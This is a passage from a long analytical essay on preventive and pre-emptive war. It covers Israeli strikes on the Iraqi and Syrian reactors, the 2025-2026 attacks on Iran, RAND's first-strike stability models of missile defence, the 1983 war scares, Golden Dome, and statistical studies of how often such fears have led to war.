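Estimates of the real increase are rough. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, said in 2003 that the staff had grown from 400 to 7,000, but his accounts of the programme have varied. Iraq wasted much of the extra effort. It was also at war with Iran until 1988, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb.

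The evidence that Osirak was a poor way to make a bomb is stronger than the evidence about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left it alone. The claim that the raid prevented an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s looks weak. Pollack's argument is harder to dismiss, because Iraq did run out of time in 1991. But that happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981. The secrecy of the new programme was itself a problem, because foreign governments learned its full size only when inspectors entered Iraq after the war.

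### The strike on Syria in 2007

In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. They showed a reactor much like the one North Korea had used to make plutonium. American officials later said that it was close to completion and could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting up. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor, but nobody had found a plant for separating the plutonium, and the agencies were not confident that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. President George W. Bush declined Israel's request because of that doubt.

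Israel bombed a Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007, before it began operating, when a strike could have contaminated the Euphrates. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years. Its leaders expected that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if he did not have to admit what he had lost. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the site and did not strike back. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

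No evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor after the raid, so the raid is the best case for the view that a strike can end a programme. But civil war broke out in Syria less than four years later, and Syria had depended on foreign help to build the first reactor. The raid prevented that reactor from starting, but it is uncertain how much it contributed to the absence of a second.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

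By June 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium for almost two decades and could make its own centrifuges, so its nuclear programme did not depend on one reactor. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The agency considers about 42 kilograms of such material enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, or within a few months. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building one. These statements do not necessarily conflict, because the first was about what Iran could do and the second about what it was doing. Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb within weeks, but it would have needed months to make a crude device and probably longer to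 fit a warhead to a missile. It also had to decide to build a weapon, and the main dispute was over whether it had made that decision.

Israel bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz, uranium facilities at Isfahan and an unfinished reactor at Arak, and killed military commanders and nuclear scientists. It did not have bombs heavy enough for Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. The fighting stopped on 24 June.

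President Donald Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in an early report that they had delayed the programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the damage very severe but thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

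The attack heavily damaged the known plants, but inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Before the attack, they had known how much there was and where Iran kept it. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July and kept inspectors away from the bombed enrichment sites. Grossi thought most of the uranium was still at those sites, but in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

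The war that began on 28 February 2026 had wider aims. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme, but he also promised to destroy its missiles and navy and urged Iranians to take over their government. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, and disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

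When the war began, the IAEA still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. The attackers struck again after eight months, which suggests they did not think the first strikes had settled the matter. Both attacks came during talks between Iran and the United States about the programme, which will probably make it harder for Iran to believe any later American promise of restraint.

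### Why some programmes were spared

None of these governments knew exactly how long it had left to act. Forecasts for Iraq ranged from months to decades, and the CIA misjudged the timing of China's test even the day before it happened. Israel could still attack Osirak and al-Kibar because it knew which building to hit at each site. American officials in 1964 did not know this about China because they had misunderstood how it was making its bomb. In Iran the attackers knew the main plants well, but after the strikes nobody outside the country could be certain where all the uranium was.

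The chance of success also depended on whether a programme's sites were all essential or could replace one another. If a bomb requires both a reactor and a separation plant, an attacker needs to destroy only one of them, but if several plants can do the same job, the attacker has to destroy them all. Suppose that an attack on any one site succeeds four times in five. The attacker then has a 96 per cent chance of stopping a programme with two essential sites, but a 64 per cent chance if the two can replace each other, and only 41 per cent if there are four such sites. Iraq and Syria were more vulnerable because each had only one reactor in the year of the attack, while Iran had moved a long way towards having sites that could replace one another.

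The threat of conventional retaliation also mattered. In 1964 American officials worried that China might retaliate against Taiwan and American bases in Asia, and in 1969 Soviet leaders worried about a ground war along their very long border with China. In 1981 Iraq was already fighting Iran and had few forces available to retaliate against Israel. Iran had long seemed able to retaliate through Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, but in 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah and damaged Iran's own air defences. Attacking Iran's programme was therefore less dangerous for Israel in 2025 than it had been ten years earlier, even though the programme was more advanced. Iran could rebuild its defences, so the danger might have grown again if Israel had waited.

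The most advanced programmes differ most from the rest in their ability to recover from an attack. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a strike may persuade a state with only a few facilities that a bomb is too expensive. A state that has already mastered enrichment can rebuild sooner, and its leaders have more invested in doing so. If they had not yet decided to build a bomb, an attack may even persuade them to. The brief gave Iran, which was attacked 14 years later, as an example. The difficulty for an attacker is that early programmes are the easiest to stop but the least certain to lead to a bomb.

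In Powell's terms, a strike that delays a programme by four or five years postpones a shift in power but does not prevent it. The delay is valuable if something else happens in the meantime. Iraq later lost a war and Syria fell into civil war, neither of which the attackers had planned. The United States did not attack China's programme, and less than eight years after the first Chinese test Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations.

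## Missile defence and the fears of the 1980s

Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, reduced to one in 1974, with no more than 100 interceptors at a site. In effect, both governments had agreed to leave their cities open to retaliation, so neither could expect to escape it by attacking first.

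President Ronald Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation to prevent nuclear war. In a speech on 23 March 1983, he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles from the ground and from orbit. Reagan admitted in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could "be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, took that view within days and accused the United States of trying to disarm his country.

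### Why a partial shield can be worse than none

Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and a first strike by either would destroy 90 per cent of the other's missiles. One of them then builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads would still land. But if its owner strikes first, the enemy has only 100 missiles left to fire back, and the shield can stop all of their warheads.

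| Warheads the shield can stop | Warheads that land if the enemy strikes first | Warheads that land if the owner strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Striking first spares the shield's owner 900 warheads, with or without the partial shield. But the partial shield helps much more if its owner has struck first. A hundred warheads can ruin a country, and each further hundred does less additional damage, so cutting an attack from 1,000 warheads to 900 saves little, while cutting it from 100 to none saves nearly everything. In Ellsberg's terms, being struck first might be worth −100 with or without the partial shield, while the shield improves the value of striking first from −70 to −10. The owner would then strike if it put the chance of an enemy attack above 10 per cent, rather than 70. With a perfect shield, it would gain nothing by striking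 first.

A partial shield puts the enemy under pressure to use its missiles before it loses them, even if the shield's owner has no intention of attacking. American governments long accepted this argument. According to NIPP (2025), a defence think tank, the United States traditionally left itself vulnerable to a large Russian or Chinese attack, partly because policymakers feared that a shield might provoke an arms race or a first strike in a crisis.

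The result changes if the enemy has the same shield and uses it to guard its missiles. Of 1,000 attacking warheads, 900 arrive and destroy 810 missiles. The enemy fires back the surviving 190, and 90 get through. A shield around a country's missiles can therefore preserve its ability to retaliate, which a shield over its opponent's cities weakens. For this reason, Anna (1985) proposed in *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* that the United States defend its missile silos first. But she also pointed out that such defences would protect people living nearby and might offer some cover to cities, so an enemy would find it hard to tell which kind of shield it was facing.

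A shield might also stop far more retaliating warheads than its stated purpose suggests. In the early 1990s American planners designed one for small attacks, such as a rogue Russian submarine commander firing up to 100 warheads. It would have needed roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground. *Strategic Defenses* (Fetter, 1994) explains why the same system might stop thousands of warheads in other circumstances. Only some of the orbiting interceptors can reach missiles launched from a single point, but if the launches come from bases all over Russia, the system can engage about six times as many land-based missiles. The victim's surviving forces would also probably fire at different times, unlike an attacker, who can launch everything at once. And a shield designed to let through no more than one warhead in a hundred has to aim several interceptors at each, so it could engage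 more warheads if its owner tolerated more leaks.

Fetter estimated that about 830 Russian warheads would survive an American surprise attack in peacetime, and about 1,600 if Russian forces were on alert. Without missile defences to stop them, even the smaller number could have killed tens of millions of Americans.

### RAND's studies of the transition

A nearly perfect shield would have taken many years to build, so the superpowers would have had to pass through a period with only partial shields. Several teams at RAND studied whether they could do so safely. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, measured a shield by the number of missile warheads it could stop. A country has assured survival if its shield can stop every warhead the enemy owns. It has conditional survival if the shield can stop only the warheads the enemy would have left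 after a first strike against it.

In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, the retired air force general Glenn Kent gave an example in which each side has a shield that stops 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads able to destroy silos, 1,200 get through. The United States is left with 800 warheads on land and 3,000 in submarines, all of which the Soviet shield can stop. If the United States strikes first, it has only 1,500 warheads able to destroy silos, and the Soviet shield stops them all. The Soviet Union then fires back 7,000, of which 3,200 land. Identical shields thus give the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first and the United States none. The example leaves out bombers, which would have offset part of the American loss.

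Kent and DeValk concluded that the transition could be safe if the shields could survive an attack and both sides added them to their existing missile forces. It would be less safe if the shields were vulnerable, or if both sides kept building silo-destroying weapons without protecting their own missiles. According to Kent's memoir, with the forces of the 1980s, the United States would also have had to build its shield nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union built its own to avoid Soviet conditional survival.

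Dean Wilkening and Kenneth Watman, also at RAND, published *Strategic Defenses and First-Strike Stability* in the same year. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, cites both studies for the view that defences can be stabilising or destabilising depending on circumstances. In Davis's example of the dangerous case, two superpowers are fighting a conventional war, and each has a substantial but vulnerable shield in space. One leader decides to destroy the enemy's shield and missiles together, trusting his own shield to limit the damage from any retaliation.

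Kent and his colleagues then looked for a single number that would let them compare one set of forces with another. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, made much the same comparison as Ellsberg had. The index that grew out of this work gives each side a cost of war:

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted).

Damage is the share destroyed of what a country values, including its people, war industry, armed forces and leadership. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that leaders care less about hurting the enemy than about being spared themselves. The index is then

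(cost of striking first ÷ cost of striking second) for the United States × the same ratio for the Soviet Union.

It equals 1 if neither side gains by going first, and 0 if either could do so at no cost.

Suppose that, without missile defences, the side that strikes first suffers 75 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent. The attacker's cost is 0.81 and the victim's is 0.875, and if the two sides are alike, the index is about 0.86. If partial defences reduce the attacker's damage to 20 per cent and the victim's to 70 per cent, the costs become 0.29 and 0.94, and the index falls to about 0.1. Each side suffers less damage than before whether it strikes first or second, but has far more to gain by striking first.

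To calculate the damage, the analysts needed the number and type of weapons on each side, how many an attack would catch on the ground, and how much the rest could destroy. They assumed, for example, that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union did, because American targets were more concentrated. The existing forces scored well. Sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert raised the score, because an attack would catch fewer of them. Arms reductions could lower it if the remaining weapons were easier to destroy.

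Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the index to missile defences. They found that a nationwide defence built by either superpower in competition with the other's missiles generally made a first strike more tempting. A defence just large enough to deal with accidents, unauthorised launches and third countries might be safe, but the first phase planned for SDI seemed too large. They also thought that both sides would need to keep effective bombers, which missile defences could not stop, in any move to a world dominated by defences.

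On Kent's map of possible shields, the index was lowest where the American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one about 2,000 to 5,000. Kent called this area a "sinkhole". He recalls showing the map to a senior SDI official, who put a finger near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be."

### What the calculations left out

Supporters of SDI explained panic in a crisis differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* traced it to the absence of defences, which leaves leaders with only the threat of retaliation to rely on. Anna added that shields around American missiles would make Soviet planners less confident of success. Kent and Thaler's finding is compatible with this if the shield mainly protects missiles, but SDI was meant to protect the whole country.

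The index also gave a fairly high score to a world in which only one superpower had a very good shield. The shielded side would be safe whether it struck first or second, and the other would be ruined either way. But the index compares forces at one moment, so it cannot measure the unshielded side's fear as the shield neared completion, which would give that side a growing reason for a preventive attack. Anna also saw this danger and argued that American nuclear weapons would have to deter Soviet military action against the shield while it was being built.

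Davis, who worked at RAND, thought that exchange calculations gave too much weight to forces and too little to the people who control them. He wrote nine short scenarios in which a leader or commander launches a first strike, mostly out of desperation and fatalism. One leader is so outraged by a small demonstration strike that he launches an all-out attack. A submarine commander hears that his homeland is under attack, loses contact and fires without authority. Davis warned of three ideas that people might come to believe in a crisis even when they were false: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to strike first, and that going second would be much worse than going first.

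RAND had already built computer models of leaders, called Ivans and Sams, that followed if-then rules instead of minimising a cost. Each simulated leader had its own temperament and picture of the opponent. A rule might raise the estimated danger of attack when the enemy dispersed its missiles, so the dispersal that improved Kent's index could also make the other side more afraid. Davis wanted to use models of this kind to expose bad reasoning, and accepted that nobody could check them against a real nuclear decision. He also suggested constantly reminding leaders that even a first strike would not save their country, though a partial shield would make that reminder less convincing.

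Kent tried to measure only the incentives created by weapons, and set aside stress, false information and misjudged intentions, which he thought nobody could quantify. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, likewise says that exchange models are useful for only a narrow class of questions, and that their main lesson, to base weapons where they can survive, is almost self-evident. So the index is more useful for identifying which forces to avoid than for estimating the chance of war.

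### The alarms of 1983

The events of autumn 1983 involved the kind of error that Kent had left aside. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Early on 26 September, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not trust the system, which had entered service only the year before. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flame of rocket engines.

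Petrov could not have started a nuclear war himself, though he is often credited with preventing one. His superiors would also have had to believe the warning, and radar would soon have failed to confirm it. Much of the story rests on his own recollections. Still, a report that the attack was real would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide how to respond, at a time when they expected the worst from Washington.

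From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a Western surprise attack since 1981, in Operation RYaN. During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and American intelligence later obtained evidence of orders to prepare nuclear weapons for use. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. The Americans did not react, so the spiral of alarm that Schelling described could not build.

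Specialists still disagree about how dangerous NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise was. The CIA concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The president's intelligence advisory board criticised that estimate in a 1990 report, made public in 2015, which said the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who edited a collection of documents on the exercise, takes the danger seriously. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Eastern European archives, calls it a "war scare that wasn't" and argues that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew it was watching an exercise. The evidence fits nervous military precautions better than a leadership about to attack, although many Soviet military records remain closed.

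These alarms came 34 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, which counts against the idea that a rivalry simply grows safer with age. Both countries had second-strike capability, a hotline and long experience of each other's exercises. But some of their technology was still new, including the satellites that misled Petrov's centre and the Pershing II missiles that began arriving in West Germany later that November. Soviet leaders feared these missiles could destroy command posts within minutes. Old rivals can go through a new transition period each time such a technology arrives.

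A raid like the one Kaysen proposed in 1961 would have been hopeless by 1983, because both sides' forces had matured to the point where no first strike could prevent a devastating reply. This made a deliberate attack far less attractive, but did much less to prevent either side from mistakenly believing that one had begun. Reagan was struck by the thought that Soviet leaders might really fear an American attack. He wrote in his diary in November 1983 that the United States should tell them it had no such intention, and he gave a more conciliatory speech in January 1984.

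### The shield announced in 2025

The United States never deployed SDI's nationwide shield. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and by the end of 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended to stop a few North Korean missiles. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to stop missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia or China.

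Golden Dome's first aims are narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add new technologies. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for orbital interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027, but the Space Force has yet to decide whether large-scale production is feasible.

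A lack of money may stop the programme before physical limits do. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of everything in Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein says his version will cost $185 billion over ten. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reported in August that officials had committed most of the available funds. Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to come through. The programme's head had warned that the work would probably end if it got no extra funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026).

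The technical obstacles are also large. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, describes a constellation of weapons that does not yet exist. Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the project in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Despite these doubts, Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for the possibility that the shield will work, perhaps with help from AI.

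Protecting American leaders from a surprise attack should make a first strike less tempting to an enemy, because the leaders could still order retaliation. A large force of orbiting interceptors is more worrying, especially for China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025. If an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, about 60 would remain, and a shield designed to stop a rogue state's missiles might stop many of those. Russia has far more warheads, so the same shield would threaten its retaliation less.

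In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that the United States should build more missile defences and offensive strike options, and stop accepting mutual vulnerability. Peters reasons that two of the three large nuclear powers could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. But Russian and Chinese leaders could use the same reasoning to justify larger forces, particularly if they expect to face American missile defences and first-strike weapons together.

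In a joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China called the American Golden Dome plan "deeply destabilizing". China later urged Washington to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, saying the shield was a sovereign American matter but would require new talks on strategic stability. Russia had been working on ways around American defences long before Golden Dome, and in October 2025 it announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. China's arsenal was also growing before the plan was announced, so the shield cannot have started that growth. According to RAND, weapons that survive an attack and can evade a shield reduce what the United States could gain from a first strike, but they also add to the arms race that the ABM Treaty was meant to slow.

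## How often such fears have led to war

American leaders feared the growing Soviet arsenal in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders feared American plans for a missile shield in the 1980s, but neither government attacked. Israel did bomb unfinished reactors in Iraq and Syria. Historians choose such episodes because they are dramatic or well documented, so these examples cannot show how often such fears lead to war. A few political scientists have tried to measure this by counting cases.

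### Three pre-emptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found other motives in those three as well.

Reiter gives two main reasons for the low number. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad and at home. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but she turned down her chief of staff's proposal to bomb first because she feared losing American help. Leaders who see the danger of a sudden war can also become more careful and try to reassure each other, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba.

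Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, adds that leaders can rarely tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or only taking precautions. In Ellsberg's terms, their estimate of the chance of an attack seldom reaches the critical risk. Betts approves of only one of the three wars, Israel's. Chinese leaders in 1950 feared that American troops would move against China once they reached its border with Korea, but Betts thinks the troops almost certainly would not have done so.

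### A count that finds almost a third

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted pre-emptive and preventive wars together and found a much larger number among the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 with more than 1,000 battle casualties. Lindley inferred states' motives from a standard database instead of studying each decision to fight. The database labels states "revisionist" if they wanted to overturn the existing order, and Lindley assumed that a state content with that order attacks only when it feels compelled to.

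| Attacker | Defender | Wars | Pre-emptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Revisionist | Content | 53 | No |

The 15 clear cases make up 19 per cent of the wars. Adding the 11 doubtful ones brings the share to 33 per cent, and Lindley's best estimate is 29 per cent.

This method produces some odd results. The Vietnam War counts as pre-emptive or preventive because the database classifies North Vietnam as revisionist and the United States as the side that made the first large attack. Lindley did not reclassify such cases, to avoid seeming to pick and choose. The method can also miss preventive wars, since it counts a state that wants territory and fears decline as a plain aggressor if its victim was content with the status quo.

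In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70 per cent when a revisionist state attacked a contented one. Lindley takes this as a sign of desperation. But the power index combines population, steel, energy, soldiers and military spending, so a new weapon would barely change it.

Part of the gap between 3 wars and about 23 comes from including preventive wars, which are harder to identify. Betts points out that most governments that start a war believe they are acting defensively, so preventive wars look common to anyone who accepts the attackers' reasons. The Office of Net Assessment's report also disputes that such wars are rare, and questions whether the two types can be separated cleanly. Using a stricter definition, RAND's *Striking First* (2006) finds that in the 60 years before 2003 the United States used large-scale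 force to remove a future threat before being attacked only once, when it invaded Grenada in 1983.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how hard it can be to tell whether such fears caused a war. On International Security's podcast (2025), the political scientist Barry Posen calls it a preventive war. In his account, NATO's military cooperation with Ukraine convinced Vladimir Putin that he had little time left to keep Ukraine out of the alliance. Others see a war of conquest, and Putin may have had both motives.

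### Expected shifts in power

Researchers can test the preventive argument without deciding which wars were preventive. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) examined whether a state is more likely to start a war against a rival it can expect to grow stronger. Actual changes in power are a poor measure of that expectation, because a successful preventive war stops the rival's rise before it appears in the data. Bell and Johnson therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and its chance of winning a later war. As that expected chance rose, so did the probability that the other state would start a war against it.

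The result supports Fearon's and Powell's reasoning as a tendency, but it does not show that most expected shifts end in war, or that leaders at the time made the same forecasts as the model. The evidence that wars are more common when technology favours the attacker is weaker. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found only mixed support for this idea.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes, planned and carried out

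Few of the wars in these samples began over a new weapon. More direct evidence comes from *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, for which Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Three things made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and sharply different foreign policy interests. An earlier version of the paper reported that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

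Statistics from so few events are imprecise. The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 per cent range from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is very probably real, but it could be large or fairly small. In 2020 other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

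Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many attacks on nuclear facilities. When it was written, states had carried out more than a dozen since 1941, mostly during wars that had already begun. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in Norway that Germany was using, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. None of the attacks targeted a democracy's nuclear program, although several democracies had considered or built nuclear weapons.

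States have also considered attacks that they did not carry out. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not agree. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea before the two countries reached an agreement.

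Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation and that American officials thought the consequences of a war in Korea would be too severe. This seems to contradict the statistical finding about deterrence. The data set may explain the discrepancy, because it includes serious plans as well as attacks. Governments may choose which programmes to consider attacking based on their fear of a particular rival, then weigh the likely consequences when deciding whether to go ahead. An analysis that combines plans and attacks could easily miss the effect of those consequences.

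### When the attacker cannot see the programme

In the simplest version of the preventive-war argument, both sides see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to arm, which a state may be able to hide. If the rival can see every such decision, there is no war, because either the state expects an attack and does not arm, or its new weapons matter too little for the rival to fight over.

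A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of secrecy. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to the state that builds it and leaves its rival 10 worse off. A weapons programme costs 3. A preventive attack always succeeds and leaves each side 2 worse off. If the rival is sure to discover a programme, it will attack, because it would rather lose 2 than 10. The state knows this, so it does not start one.

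Suppose the rival finds proof of a real programme only half the time and never finds false proof. If it attacked only when it had proof, starting a programme would be worth 1 on average to the state, so the state would start one. But if the state always did so, the rival would attack even without proof, and starting a programme would no longer be worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, the state starts a programme with probability one-third, and a rival that has found no proof attacks with probability one-quarter.

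A rival that has found nothing still faces a one-in-five chance that there is a hidden programme. Its expected loss from not attacking is 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as its loss from attacking. So four out of five attacks without proof hit a state that was not building a bomb. If the loss from attacking falls to 1, a one-in-ten chance is enough to justify an attack, and nine out of ten of these attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming.

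The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that no longer existed. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) describes similar mistakes. In 1998 the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan on weak evidence that it made chemical weapons, and American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 targeted a dormant programme.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe consider when an attack is likely to come. In their *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), a programme takes an uncertain amount of time, and the rival sees only imperfect signs of its progress. Waiting gives the programme time to fail or the two sides time to make a deal, but the bomb may arrive first. Suppose an attack would cost the rival 10 and a bomb 20, and that each year in which the bomb does not arrive there is a 30 per cent chance that the problem goes away. If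 the chance of the bomb arriving this year is *p*, waiting a year and then attacking if necessary costs

20*p* + 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *p*) = 7 + 13*p*.

The rival should attack now only if this is more than 10, which requires *p* to be above about 23 per cent. A patient rival may therefore leave an early programme alone and attack when it thinks the bomb is close. It may start an unnecessary war if it overestimates the programme's progress, or miss its chance if it underestimates that progress, as the CIA did with China.

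An earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012), covers new weapons in general. It argues that when one side already has a weapon, war is more likely if the other side's getting it would cause a large, probable and lasting shift in power. One of its examples is the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Māori tribes that had bought muskets from European traders attacked rivals who had few or none. The fighting killed perhaps 20,000 people and died down after muskets had spread to most tribes. The wars are an unusually good example of a transition period that was more dangerous than what followed, although old feuds also drove the fighting, and missionaries and British rule may have helped to end it. Counts of wars between recognised states do not include them.

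Uncertainty can also favour peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from both sides' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know what shifts are coming. A state that is unsure how much a new weapon would shift power therefore has a reason to wait, although uncertainty about whether a rival is building one can provoke an attack.

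### What the low numbers leave open

Reiter's three wars are 4.5 per cent of 67 wars, but only about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 2,300 disputes in the databases Lindley used in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Neither figure measures how often states that seriously feared an attack, or a dangerous decline, went on to strike first, which is what a leader in a crisis would want to know. Nobody has a complete list of those occasions, and even a good list might not help much with forecasting. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions thought to cause war are also present in crises that end peacefully, so predicting which crises will become wars may be little better than guessing.

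The samples are also small. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and none of them suffered an attack on its programme before it had its first bomb. If each had faced a one-in-four chance of attack, independently of the others, all ten would have escaped about 6 per cent of the time. A very high risk is therefore unlikely, but a substantial one is possible. The sample is biased too, because it excludes states that never built a bomb, including Iraq and Syria, whose reactors Israel destroyed.

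Near misses usually go unrecorded. If four crises each had a one-in-five chance of ending in an attack, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four passed peacefully, and a database of wars would then look the same as if there had been no danger. The raid on Kahuta that India called off is in Fuhrmann's survey only because people who knew about it eventually talked. Other governments may have kept similar plans secret.

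Caution makes such fears less likely to lead to war. When Debs and Monteiro assume that rivals can see everything, the threat of attack deters anyone from starting a dangerous programme, so there are no attacks. The leaders Reiter describes also avoid war partly because they fear it. A peaceful record is therefore no evidence that the fear was groundless, and leaders who took it as proof of safety might drop the precautions that had kept the peace.

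The low rate at which such fears have led to war is still a sensible starting point for a new technology. States have feared decline or surprise far more often than they have attacked, so the strong incentive a weapon creates to strike first is not enough to make war likely. Someone who predicts war should explain what is different this time, such as a faster shift in power, a programme that is harder to see or an attack that would bring the attacker fewer losses. Any of these could make the past rate an underestimate, and most past cases involved armies that took days or weeks to mobilise or reactors that took years to build.

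The best historical guide also depends on the kind of attack. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, far too few for it to count among Lindley's 79 wars. If a new technology can be attacked with little effort and few deaths, the record of strikes on nuclear facilities is a better guide than the record of wars, and those strikes have been more common than pre-emptive wars.

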